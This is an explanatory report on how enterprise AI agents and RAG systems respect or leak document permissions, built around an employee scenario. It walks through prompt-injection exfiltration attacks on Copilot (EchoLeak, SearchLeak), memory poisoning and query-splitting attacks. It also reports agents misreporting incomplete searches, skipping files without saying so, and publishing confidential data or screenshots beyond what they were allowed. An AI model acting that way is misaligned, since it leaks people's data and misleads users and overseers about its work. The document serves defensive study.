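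The case in Ben's company is more worrying. A human resources site there is open to all staff, and Restricted Content Discovery is supposed to keep it out of Copilot. If a colleague builds an agent that uses the site, it might find the restructuring plan for anyone who asks. Kusenberg and Karafilov did not test a site open to a large group, so Heil advises companies to treat this as a hypothesis and test it themselves.

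### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Even if the company corrects every permission, an attacker may be able to use the rights that Ben needs for his work. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (*EchoLeak*, 2025) call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a production AI system to leak data.

The attacker needed no account at the victim's organisation and only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question from the employee, it followed the instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's program to send internal information to the attacker's server, without the employee having to click on anything.

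The attack could send an outsider emails, spreadsheets, chats and other data that Copilot could read for the victim. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found related problems in May. Microsoft finished the fix that month, before Aim published its research on 11 June. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers.

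SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, affected Copilot's enterprise search. The victim only had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then followed instructions in the link, searched the victim's data and let the result reach the attacker.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) demonstrates the attack by extracting an email's subject line, which may contain a login code. According to Varonis, the attack could also reach calendars, meeting notes and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, including salary information. The attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access" without logging in. Varonis sells data-security products, but Microsoft itself rated the flaw critical.

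Microsoft again fixed the problem on its own servers. It had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. SearchLeak scored 6.5 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, partly because it required a click, while EchoLeak scored 9.3.

These fixes blocked particular ways of getting data out of Copilot, and researchers have kept finding others. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, another chain of flaws, which Varonis had found and Microsoft had patched on its servers.

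### Why the permission filter could not stop these attacks

In both attacks, the victim was allowed to read everything Copilot retrieved, so even a perfect filter would have removed nothing. The breach happened afterwards, when information passed from Copilot to someone else. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* similarly notes that Copilot limits employees to their own data, but that this data can be sensitive.

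Ben's answer passes the view consistency test because it depends only on documents he may read. Any text that reaches the attacker's server fails the test, because it depends on Ben's documents and the attacker may read none of the company's documents. The index can't apply the test to the attacker, because it receives a valid search from Ben and no information about where the answer will go.

Using Ben's rights still limits the damage. The same attack could reach all 1,000 documents under a service credential, but only 100 under Ben's rights, or 40 after the company corrects the permissions on the human resources site. His mailbox would be within reach in either case. Correcting oversharing makes most employees less valuable targets, but an attacker could still reach data through someone who needs it, such as the salary files through the payroll manager.

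Preventing the attack requires a control outside the document filter. Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to the same three conditions as the Supabase attack. The fixes to Copilot mainly addressed one of them, the ability to send data out. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents process trusted and untrusted data together, and that the long-term solution is to redesign the agents.

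Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping emails from outside the organisation separate from internal documents, for example by marking the emails and instructing the model not to follow commands in them. Like Supabase's warnings, this depends on the model following the instruction.

A filter could help if it considered who wrote a document as well as who may read it. For example, Copilot could leave out emails from strangers whenever it works with confidential files. But Ben could then no longer ask Copilot to compare a customer's complaint with an internal design, since that task needs both. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's repairs reportedly included options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some situations.

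### Microsoft's tools for narrowing access

Microsoft says that Copilot respects existing permissions and that organisations are responsible for setting them correctly. It also calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot and publishes a plan for reducing it. The plan has an optional pilot phase, a deployment phase and continuing checks afterwards.

Many of the tools belong to SharePoint Advanced Management, and Microsoft (2026) includes features from this package with Copilot licences. Microsoft lists reports that identify widely shared sites, reviews in which site owners check access, and controls that restrict a site. The main controls differ in whether Ben can still open the file:

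| Control | Effect | Can Ben still open the file? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits organisation-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites | Yes | Files he owns or has opened before |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides one site from organisation-wide search and Copilot | Yes | Searches within the site and, in the 2026 test, an agent's list of files |
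| Exclusion from search | Keeps a site out of the tenant-level index | Yes | Direct access to the site |
| Data loss prevention (DLP) policy for Copilot | Stops Copilot from processing files with certain sensitivity labels | Yes | Files without the right label |
| Restricted access control | Limits who may enter the site | Only if the company includes him | Attacks on people who still have access |

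Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes the approved list as a way to gain time while administrators check permissions. Restricted Content Discovery has the same purpose. Only the last control in the table removes Ben's access to the restructuring plan. The company could also correct the site's ordinary permissions or encrypt the plan so that he can't read it.

Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites with Restricted Content Discovery gives Copilot less material and can make its answers inaccurate or incomplete. Office 365 IT Pros nevertheless recommends hiding every doubtful site at first and reopening sites when employees show that they need them. This order seems sensible because a company can correct an incomplete answer more easily than it can undo the disclosure of confidential information such as salaries.

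### Evidence that the tools work

Public evidence consists mostly of small demonstrations. Microsoft claims that Restricted Content Discovery hides files from SharePoint search and Copilot, and Kusenberg and Karafilov's test supports this for two documents. Office 365 IT Pros shows Copilot finding nothing of interest when a user asks about salaries, but one question doesn't rule out that another wording would find salary information.

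The DLP policy has not always worked. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails with a confidential label, although customers had set policies to prevent this. According to John, the error affected emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so users received summaries of messages they could already read.

Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains how to test such a policy by asking Copilot the same question before and after turning the policy on. He warns that citations and titles can still leak information with the policy on. A title such as "Plan to close the server team" would tell Ben most of what he wanted to know. Bertram also warns that users can get around the block by uploading a file with their question.

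Microsoft uses its own tools to catch and report oversharing by its employees, which shows that it considers the tools useful but not how much oversharing they miss. A stronger test would compare what many employees could learn from the same questions before and after a clean-up. Heil recommends a small version of this test for agents, asking the same question from three accounts (the agent's builder, an ordinary member of the site and someone without access) in both the test window and the published version. In Ben's company, the ordinary member's account would be the most informative, because it would show whether an agent can still find the restructuring plan for someone who was never supposed to read it.

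## Queries written by a language model

When Ben asks Copilot or another agent a question, a language model writes the searches sent to the index. It may write a dozen for one question, in words Ben never used. The engine can filter these searches just as it filters a person's, but the agent then combines the results, and Ben may see only the agent's account of them.

### What the engine's filter guarantees

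Let Q be any query and P the permission condition that the engine derives from Ben's login. The engine returns only documents that satisfy both:

results(Q and P) ⊆ documents that satisfy P

This is true for every Q, whether it came from Ben, a model or the author of a planted instruction.

Suppose the company has closed the human resources site to Ben again, so that he may read only engineering's 40 documents. Of the six falcon documents, four belong to human resources and two to payroll. Ben asks his agent for all falcon files, including those of human resources, and the model writes a filter that names both departments:

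```sql
group_id in ('engineering', 'human-resources')
```

If this is the only filter, Ben receives the four human resources documents. If the engine uses AND to combine it with its own condition, `group_id = 'engineering'`, he receives nothing, because no engineering document mentions falcon. With AND, the model's filter can only narrow the set of documents that the engine's condition allows.

The way the two conditions are joined matters. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so an application that pastes them together as text, without parentheses, can undo its own filter:

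```sql
where group_id = 'human-resources' or group_id = 'engineering'
  and group_id = 'engineering'
```

This query returns every human resources document. An engine that applies its condition separately from the query text avoids the problem.

The per-user filter must also apply to everything the query reads, not just what it returns. *AgentCrypt* (2025) describes a user who may see Alice's salary but not Charlie's, and who asks for Alice's salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and for zero otherwise. An application that checks only the result will let Alice's salary through, which reveals that Charlie earns more than $100,000. Under row-level security in PostgreSQL, the query cannot read Charlie's row, so the answer is the same whatever he earns.

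If these conditions are met, the guarantee for direct retrieval applies to agents as fully as it does to people, with the same known gaps, such as Elasticsearch's ranking scores.

### What the model writes and what an application can check

Agents reach an index through tools that leave the model more or less freedom:

| Design | What the model writes | What the application can check in advance |
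|---|---|---|
| Fixed search tool | The search words | The permission filter, because the application writes it |
| Metadata filters | Search words and values such as a department or date | Each value, against a list of those the user may use |
| SQL or Elasticsearch queries | The whole query | The tables, fields and operations that the query names, but seldom which documents it will return |

With a fixed tool, the model can request another department's documents only in the search words, which don't affect the filter.

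Model-written metadata filters are useful for narrowing a search to last month's reports, but they make poor permission filters, partly because a server may ignore them. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent several versions of a request to a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size. A correct request for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees matched 28,417 people. With the job written as "vice_president" instead of "vp", the request matched none. With a hyphen instead of a comma in the range, it matched 160,884, the same number as with no range. The server had discarded the filter and reported success. If only a model-written department filter kept Ben from seeing the payroll files, a similar formatting error could let him see them.

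Li and colleagues tested 219 altered requests across 27 vendors. When the tool's formal description defined the permitted values in a way that a program could check, all 111 faulty requests produced an error. When only a sentence explained the permitted values, 44 of 61 faulty requests failed silently. In one experiment, models chose a wrong value on all 88 attempts when the description only gave examples. After the full list was added to the formal description, none of 89 attempts failed. An application should therefore define a list of permitted departments for each user and reject any other value, although enforcing the permission in the search engine's own filter is still safer.

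A program can inspect an SQL query before it runs. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an open-source parser to list every table, column and operation in a query, including columns that appear only in a join or a sort order. They permitted the query if the role had permission for everything on the list.

The advance check works well for tables and columns but is harder for rows, because a program would have to work out whether the query's conditions can ever match a forbidden row. A view can also hide the tables behind it from a simple parser. The check is still worthwhile when the database enforces permissions itself, since the application can tell Ben that he lacks access to a column instead of showing him a database error. Fei and colleagues point out that a database that only rejects queries is safe but may leave the user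 without a usable answer.

### Permission rules in the prompt

Some applications skip the filter and put the access rules in the model's instructions, for example "The user is an engineer. Do not show documents from other departments." The model then has to apply the rule to each question, and it sometimes fails.

Fei and colleagues measured how often. They took three collections of database questions with known correct queries and added invented but plausible job roles, each with a list of permitted columns and operations. This gave 21,502 combinations of question and role over 53 databases. The model received the role's permissions in its prompt and had to write a query or refuse. The table shows the percentage of all requests on which it broke the rules:

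| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 |

LiveSQLBench has the largest databases. Failures were generally more common on harder questions and on those involving more tables. Snowflake's small model, trained specifically to write SQL, rarely refused a request.

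These rates overstate the leakage somewhat, because they include cases where a model should have refused but answered using only permitted columns. The user then gets a wrong answer but no secret. GPT-5-mini broke the rules on 12.7 per cent of the BIRD questions, but it tried to read a forbidden column in only about 4.5 per cent. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A 4.5 per cent failure rate would still be very high for a permission system, and Ben can ask again in different words.

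The benchmark mostly restricts columns, whereas Ben's filter selects documents. In a small additional test with restrictions on rows, GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2 per cent of cases and wrongly refused in 9.2 per cent. DeepSeek's non-reasoning version broke the rules in half of the cases.

Several remedies helped less than expected. Fei and colleagues removed the forbidden tables and columns from the description given to the model. This doubled GPT-5-mini's failure rate on BIRD to 26.8 per cent, because the model guessed the names of missing columns or used the columns it had to answer a different question. Training on examples of correct refusals cut one model's failure rate on Spider from 50 to 6 per cent, but the model then wrongly refused a fifth of all requests.

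A second model can check the query that the first one writes. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this on their own versions of the text-to-SQL benchmarks Spider and BIRD. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini alone let through 24 per cent of the requests it should have refused. A separate checking step reduced this to 5 per cent, though more than a fifth of the refusals were still mistakes. All the designs became less reliable as the permission rules grew longer.

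Both research teams checked which answers were right with an ordinary program that compares a query with the permissions. A company can run the same kind of program on the model's query, so there is little reason to let a model make the decision.

Rules in a prompt can also lose their effect during a long conversation. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that analyse databases for their users. In one attack, the user made harmless requests until their results drew the model's attention away from the rules, then asked for something forbidden. On the open-source system DB-GPT, this worked in 12 per cent of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 and in 44 per cent with DeepSeek V3.2. It never worked on the commercial product Databricks Genie. A search engine's filter can also have bugs, as Elasticsearch's record shows, but it doesn't weaken as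 the conversation gets longer.

Prompt rules are still useful for improving the model's replies. If the prompt includes a rule that Ben can't see payroll data, the model can tell him so immediately instead of running ten searches that return nothing.

### Combining answers that are each allowed

If the search engine filters correctly, Ben's agent can run a thousand searches and counts and still learn about only the same 40 documents. Extra queries become a problem in two situations.

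One case is when the company publishes totals that include records the user may not read. As the payroll example showed, two totals are enough to find Carol's salary, and a tracker needs only a few more. This used to require someone who knew the method and had the patience to apply it, but an agent can now plan the queries, run them and do the arithmetic.

The other problem involves no hidden data. Suppose Ben may read the finance director's travel calendar, a list of visitors and an order for new door signs. Each is harmless, but together they might show that the company is about to buy a rival. An answer that combines them still passes the view consistency test. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the difficulty as deciding whether a user who may read each document may also have the result of a function that combines them, and calls this unsolved in the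 general case. Agents make it harder because they choose documents as they go, so nobody can review the combination in advance.

Wang and colleagues tested whether data agents would reveal protected values through queries that were each permitted, for example by subtracting one total from another. They tried two versions of the attack. In one, the user planned the queries. In the other, the user gave a single broad task and the agent planned them. Each system faced 25 attempts at each version, and the table shows how many per cent succeeded:

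| System | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 44 | 40 |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 4 |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28 | 8 |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 8 |
| BigQuery's data agent | 12 | 12 |
| Databricks Genie | 0 | 4 |

An unskilled user can sometimes get protected data by asking for it in general terms, but with three of the four models in DB-GPT this worked only once or twice in 25 attempts. The success rates don't distinguish an agent that refused from one that failed to work out the steps. Any unauthorised effect counted as a success, so a successful attempt may not have revealed the full protected value.

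The researchers also chose these attacks partly to exploit agents that connect through a shared account with wide access. The results therefore don't show which attacks would still be possible if the engine applied each user's own filter. No published experiment seems to have measured that, or to have asked an agent to count hidden documents using ranking scores.

There is more evidence that agents can combine harmless facts into sensitive ones. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an attack that split forbidden requests into innocent-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71 per cent of 14 business scenarios. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents could identify people by linking details that don't identify anyone on their own with other sources. Safeguards reduced this but could also make the agents worse at legitimate work. In *The Sum Leaks More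 Than Its Parts* (2025), several agents each held a harmless table, such as one linking customer numbers to names and another linking them to products. The sensitive fact emerged only when another agent combined their answers. A company with separate assistants for travel, purchasing and personnel has a similar arrangement, but the researchers split the facts deliberately, and facts in real documents may be harder to combine.

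### What the query log shows

If Ben types "falcon budget" into a search box, the log shows what he was looking for. But if he asks an agent why his team can't hire anyone this year, the agent may search for "hiring freeze", "budget transfer" and "restructuring". An auditor who sees those searches under Ben's name could conclude that he was prying into confidential plans.

Queries that look harmless can also serve a sensitive task. If Ben asks his agent to work out who is about to leave the company, it might search for "handover notes" and "farewell lunch". The attack in which the agent plans the queries has the same effect, because the database receives only ordinary requests and not the task that connects them. If the agent is following a planted instruction, the purpose of the queries is neither Ben's nor the model's.

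A delegated token can show that an agent searched on Ben's behalf, but not why. To show why, the company has to store his original question with the same identifier as the searches it led to. No experiment appears to have tested how well auditors can infer a user's purpose from an agent's queries, with or without the original question, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

### When the agent reports a partial result as complete

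Search results look the same whether or not a filter has removed documents. A person who searches the company's index probably knows that some documents are off limits, but an employee who uses an agent reads only its summary. That summary may say that the company has no plans to close his team, even if the filter removed documents describing such plans.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a related problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. One of the assistant's search tools returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", but the archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920. Jeffries gave three models the same search results with two descriptions, one like the original and one that stated the limits, and collected 1,200 answers.

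Answers about result totals claimed more than the search supported in 62 per cent of cases with the original kind of wording and in none with the clear wording. For searches that had covered only part of a long document, the share fell from 100 to 8 per cent. The clear versions also included instructions on how to treat the result, so the facts alone may not explain the improvement.

Having a second model check the answers did not help without those facts. Jeffries showed three models false answers about coverage, totals and estimates. The models accepted all 90 when the answers appeared with the original wording and rejected all 90 when they appeared with the clear wording.

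An empty result is just as easy to misread. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models noticed that a search had silently failed in only 12 per cent of cases. In 41 per cent, they told the user that what they had looked for didn't exist. Under a permission filter, Ben's agent could likewise say that there are no documents about falcon, which would give no secret away but would be false.

Vector search rarely returns even an empty result as a warning. In a comparable test in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), researchers deleted the documents that contained an answer, but the search tool still returned the usual number of passages. They found that the wording of a refusal determined whether the agent stopped and said it had no answer.

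Sometimes an agent has information showing that its results may be incomplete but doesn't report it. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a model that treated five calendar entries as the complete list, although the tool's instructions said it returned at most five results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security review in which GPT-5.6-terra never opened 25 of 100 files and didn't mention this in its report.

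None of these experiments used a permission filter, and Jeffries' solution can't be used unchanged with one. His clear wording included the number of additional matching documents, 4,752. If a tool told Ben's agent that six more documents matched "falcon", it would reveal what the filter is meant to hide. A safe notice has to be identical for every search, for example "These results include only documents that the user may read. Others may exist." This notice would pass the view consistency test because it doesn't depend on the hidden documents.

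Whether agents would pass on such a notice is untested. One of Jeffries' cases suggests they might not do so reliably. He labelled document numbers clearly so that models wouldn't mistake them for the numbers of scanned pages, but 94 per cent of the answers still contained the mistake. The application can avoid relying on the model by displaying the notice beside every answer.

### Limits on queries and audits of whole sessions

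**Query budgets.** A company could limit how many queries each user's agents may run in a day. This would stop attacks that need thousands of searches and limit the queries run by agents stuck in loops. But finding Carol's salary by subtraction takes two queries and an honest question may take 20, so a budget low enough to prevent subtraction would make the agent useless. The limit also has to apply to each user rather than to the agent's login, or one busy department could use up everyone's allowance. Even with per-user limits, two colleagues can pool their budgets.

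**Restricted query languages.** A tool that offers only fixed team totals, like the payroll dashboard, addresses subtraction more directly than a budget does, except when a team's membership changes. But a fixed set of queries prevents an agent from answering questions nobody anticipated, which is much of its appeal. A restricted tool can also make answers less reliable. Li and colleagues describe models that weaken a request until it fits the values a tool accepts. Similarly, when Fei and colleagues hid columns from GPT-5-mini, it answered different questions from the ones it was asked. Restricting queries also doesn't prevent an agent from combining harmless facts from documents that Ben may read in full.

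**Session audits.** Wang and colleagues recommend controls that track what an agent has disclosed over a whole session, but they tested none. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a model could do this monitoring. The researchers compiled 540 conversations with a database, some harmless and some using one of nine methods to extract protected data step by step. GPT-4o judged 79 per cent of them correctly. It recognised 92 per cent of the attacks that subtract one group from another, but only half of those that infer a value from sums and averages. An eight-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task judged 85 per cent of the conversations correctly. Most detection methods became less accurate as conversations grew longer.

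GPT-4o also flagged about 9 per cent of the harmless conversations. Real attacks are presumably rare, so false alarms would probably outnumber them. If ten of a company's 10,000 sessions were attacks, a monitor with GPT-4o's error rates would catch about seven and raise more than 900 false alarms. Current models may be considerably better, but even with one false alarm per hundred sessions, a monitor would raise about 100 while catching seven to ten attacks.

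Ben can also avoid a session audit by starting a new session or involving a colleague. To catch this, the company would have to track what groups of people could learn together over months, and someone would have to list the secret conclusions for the monitor. Research has focused more on such attacks than on defences against them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. Of the attack papers, 31 described attacks meant to have effects across many queries or records, but only two of the defence papers addressed such attacks.

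For now, session records are probably more useful for investigating a suspected leak than for blocking one. An investigator who already knows what leaked can search for the sessions that accessed the relevant documents, and a false lead wastes some of the investigator's time but doesn't interrupt anyone else's work.

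## Summaries, graphs, caches and memories made from restricted documents

Agents write summaries, stored answers and notes from the documents they find. This derived data has its own permissions, or none. If the payroll manager's agent summarises the falcon files and saves the summary in a folder open to all staff, Ben can read it even though the filter on the falcon files still works. A transform that writes pay totals to a second index can expose them in the same way.

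*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that information can leak at many points between the database and the answer. A filter on the source documents covers only one of these points. Few of the papers stated exactly which kind of leak they addressed.

### Who may read a summary of ten documents

Suppose an agent summarises ten project reports every Monday. All engineers may read eight of them, but only managers may read the other two. The company could choose any of these rules for the summary:

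| Rule | What Ben gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who may read all ten reports can read it | Nothing | Ben loses a summary of eight reports he may read |
| The agent writes a version for each reader from the reports that person may read | A summary of eight reports | More work for the model, and versions that disagree |
| Everyone can read it | A summary of all ten reports | The company discloses the two restricted reports |

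The strictest rule is the intersection of the source permissions:

readers(summary) = readers(report 1) ∩ readers(report 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(report 10)

The audience for a summary can shrink quickly as more reports go into it. If each report were open to a random 90 per cent of staff, only 35 per cent could read a summary of ten reports, and about 0.5 per cent a summary of fifty. Real permissions overlap more than this, but a single report with few readers is enough to hide the whole summary from almost everyone.

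Programmers can also get this rule wrong. An ordinary document filter admits Ben if he belongs to any group on the document's list, but to read the summary he must belong to at least one group on each of the ten lists. If a program merges the lists into one, the filter admits Ben because he is an engineer, and he can read the managers' material in the summary.

The second rule needs only two versions in this example, because the restricted reports have the same readers. If each of the ten reports had its own list of readers, there could be up to 1,023 versions, though never more than the number of readers. When a report changes, the agent has to rewrite every version that includes it.

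The agent must also write Ben's version from the eight reports alone. If it writes a full summary and then deletes the secret parts, it could leave in a sentence such as "the launch will probably slip", which only a restricted report supports. Even when written from the eight reports, Ben's version may mislead him by describing the project as on schedule, because both reports about the delay are missing, much as the team leader's pay total left out a salary.

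Leaving the summary open makes sense if someone with authority over the two restricted reports has read it and approved it for everyone. Otherwise, the company overshares information from those reports every Monday.

### How a graph leads from permitted documents to forbidden ones

A knowledge graph links passages of text to the people, companies and systems they mention, which are its "entities". Some RAG systems use a graph to find related material that a search by meaning would miss. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured what happens when such a system filters the search but not the graph. In Ben's company, it could happen like this:

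1. Ben asks which servers his team rents. The vector search applies his filter and returns ten passages from engineering documents.
2. One passage mentions a supplier, CloudCorp, so the system moves to CloudCorp's entry in the graph. Many departments mention CloudCorp, so the entry has no owner and no permissions.
3. The system follows the links from CloudCorp to other passages that mention it, including one from the falcon budget.
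4. The language model receives all these passages and answers Ben.

Thornton compares the graph program to a confused deputy, because it can read the whole graph and uses that access for a user who can't.

The main experiment used 1,000 invented documents from four organisations that share a system. The test user was an engineer with medium clearance at one of them. Thornton also used 50,000 emails from Enron, treating departments as separate organisations, and 887 sections of annual reports by American companies, divided by industry. The table shows the results without a permission check on the graph, and how much material remained after Thornton added one. An "item" is a passage or an entity.

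| Collection | Queries that fetched forbidden items | Forbidden items per query | All items per query | Items left after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 95 per cent | 16.0 | 110 | 56 |
| Enron emails | 70 per cent | 7.1 | 45 | 25 |
| Annual reports | 9 per cent | 0.4 | 39 | 22 |

Vector search alone returned no forbidden items from any collection. In the graph, every leak began exactly two links from a permitted passage, connected to it through a shared entity.

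The 95 per cent figure is for ordinary questions, so users could cause a leak without meaning to. Thornton had deliberately placed some shared names in the invented documents, but a version without them still leaked on 93 per cent of test queries designed to provoke leaks. The program that extracted entities had also picked up dates, sums of money and general terms, and these connected unrelated documents.

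These rates are weak evidence of how often a real company's system would leak, because Thornton assigned secrecy levels to the Enron emails by keyword, and the annual reports are public documents with invented restrictions. But the differences between the collections suggest that leaks become more common when departments mention more of the same things.

Forbidden items in the model's context don't always reach the user. Thornton scored how far leaked entities appeared in the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the model and the collection. Ben could still ask a follow-up question about anything the first answer left out.

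### What the permission check changed

Thornton's main remedy compares each item's organisation and secrecy level with the user's and removes the items that fail. Leaks fell to zero in all three collections, and typical response times hardly changed. The drop to zero was predictable because the check uses the same labels as the experiment and removes exactly what the experiment counts as a leak. The result shows that the check was applied at the right point, but it doesn't show that a company's labels would be correct.

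The program followed all the links first and filtered the items afterwards, although Thornton and Xu and colleagues both describe the design as authorization at every "hop", or link. As a side effect, the check removed every entity, since entities had no owner, and the average number of permitted items in the invented collection fell from 94 to 56. Forbidden passages also used up places, because the program collected at most 100 items from the graph before filtering. If somebody deleted the falcon budget, a different passage could take its place in Ben's results, so the design fails the view consistency test even when it leaks no text.

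Checking during the walk would avoid using up places, but the walk would stop at CloudCorp, which has no owner. Thornton therefore proposes labelling each entity with all the organisations whose documents mention it. The walk could pass through an entity if its label included the user's organisation, and the system would check each passage reached through that entity. Thornton has not tested this design.

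Labeling only the entities would probably not be enough. In Thornton's system, the model receives an entity's name, its type and up to three of its relationships. Ben would pass the check for CloudCorp because his own documents mention it. If one of the three relationships were "CloudCorp supplies falcon", extracted from a document hidden from him, he could learn this without fetching any forbidden passage. This would not have counted as a leak in the experiment, which treated entities without an owner as neutral. Each relationship therefore needs its own label, based on the documents that support it.

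Liu, Zhang and Wang, in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give another reason to protect relationships. They attacked graph-based systems and found that these may leak less original text than ordinary RAG but are much more vulnerable to attacks that extract entities and relationships.

### Answer caches shared between users

An assistant can save time and money by storing its answers. When a new question is the same as an earlier one, or close to it in meaning, the assistant returns the stored answer without searching. If the payroll manager asks for the falcon budget at 9:00 and Ben asks at 9:05, a shared cache gives him the manager's answer. The search engine can't apply Ben's role because it receives no query.

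The 2020 flaw in Elasticsearch's scrolling searches was similar, but it required Ben to repeat a colleague's exact query. A cache that matches questions by meaning is easier to exploit because he doesn't have to guess the manager's exact words.

A separate cache for each user prevents this but saves much less. Suppose 200 employees ask about the holiday rules on the same day. The model writes one answer with a shared cache and 200 with separate ones. As a compromise, people with identical permissions could share a cache. If the company had five sets of permissions, the model would write five answers. But each set has to include files shared with individuals, and in a company where people often share files that way, almost everyone's set would be unique.

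The assistant could instead store a list of sources with each answer and check whether Ben may read all of them. This fails for answers that depend on documents they don't cite. Suppose the manager's agent compares every project's budget and replies that the search project is the only one on target. It cites only that project's budget, which Ben may read, but he also learns from the answer that every other project has missed its target.

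Caching a "nothing found" answer causes the opposite problem. If Ben asks for documents about falcon, his agent correctly finds none, and the cache stores "There are no documents about falcon" with an empty list of sources. Everyone passes a permission check on an empty list, so the payroll manager may receive this answer even though it is false for her.

### Agent memory that outlives a permission

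Many agents keep notes between conversations so that they don't have to repeat their work. Suppose Ben joins the falcon team in May, and his agent writes down the budget. He leaves the team in July, and an administrator removes his access. The index stops returning the falcon files, but when Ben asks about the budget in August, his agent can still answer from its notes.

A note can last for years, whereas the delays described earlier, such as a nightly synchronisation or a token that is still valid, last hours. If the agent deletes notes after 30 days, a note can remain for at most 30 days after Ben loses permission. But if each use of a note restarts the 30 days, a note that Ben asks about every week will never expire.

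Maheshwar's demonstration avoided this problem because the program checked permissions and searched again after Kim lost access to an article. An agent that had saved its first answer could have given Kim that answer again without a new check or search.

An agent's memory can expose more than Ben's own. Ben may remember the budget, and no administrator can delete that, but the agent may have saved details from documents that it opened and he never did. It can also reproduce figures exactly, long after he would have forgotten them. If several people share the agent, a new colleague who has never had access to falcon could ask for the budget and get it from notes the agent made while working for Ben.

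Xu and colleagues list memory, documents and graphs as stores of knowledge that a system has to protect. Their survey includes three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory to change what it later retrieves or does. A planted instruction can therefore keep influencing the agent after the company deletes the document it came from.

### Replies that other people can read

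A search engine filters by the rights of the person who asks, but an agent may put its answer in a ticket, a shared channel or a public web page. As in the group chat with Dana, everyone who can read the place where the answer appears must be allowed to read every source:

readers(place) ⊆ readers(source), for every source

If the agent posts to the public web, all its sources have to be public. A shared channel is harder to judge because its membership changes. Every current member may be allowed to see an answer, but someone who joins later and reads the old messages may not be.

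Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports an experiment by Cyberhaven, a data-security company. Its researchers built a simulated marketing department and told agents to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read the relevant internal documents, some of which were marked as confidential, including board papers and customer data.

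The agents made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models did so in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those they published entire confidential files. The other two models disclosed confidential information in 30 of their 40 runs. The agents often recognised during the task that the information was confidential but published it anyway.

Asking for approval did not help much. In 69 of the 87 cases, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user replied. The researchers programmed the simulated user to tell agents to use their own judgement, so the test doesn't show how often a clear "no" would have stopped them.

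A program classified the results. People reviewed 29 of the runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the program's classification in 26. The experiment used one invented company and one task, so the 87 per cent is not an estimate for agents in general. Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software that tracks where data came from and where it goes, and promotes this as a way to stop such leaks. It did not test its own product for securing agents.

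In a larger case, the security company Glow found over 13,000 screenshots of real companies' internal systems on GitHub, where anyone could open them, according to Heaton (2026) in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. The screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and showed customers' billing records, an internal payments console and unreleased features. Ferreira (2026), in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, adds that the organisations included Fortune 500 companies and a frontier AI lab.

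The developers had asked coding agents to show how a page looked before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a proposed change, so the agents uploaded the screenshots to new public repositories and linked to them from the private discussion. Glow reproduced this behaviour in a laboratory.

A screenshot is also derived data. The payments console may require a login and show each employee only certain records, but a screenshot of it has neither restriction. The leak was hard to find because 93 per cent of cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, which a check of the company's own account would miss. Heaton points out that the usual scanners look for secrets in text, not in pictures.

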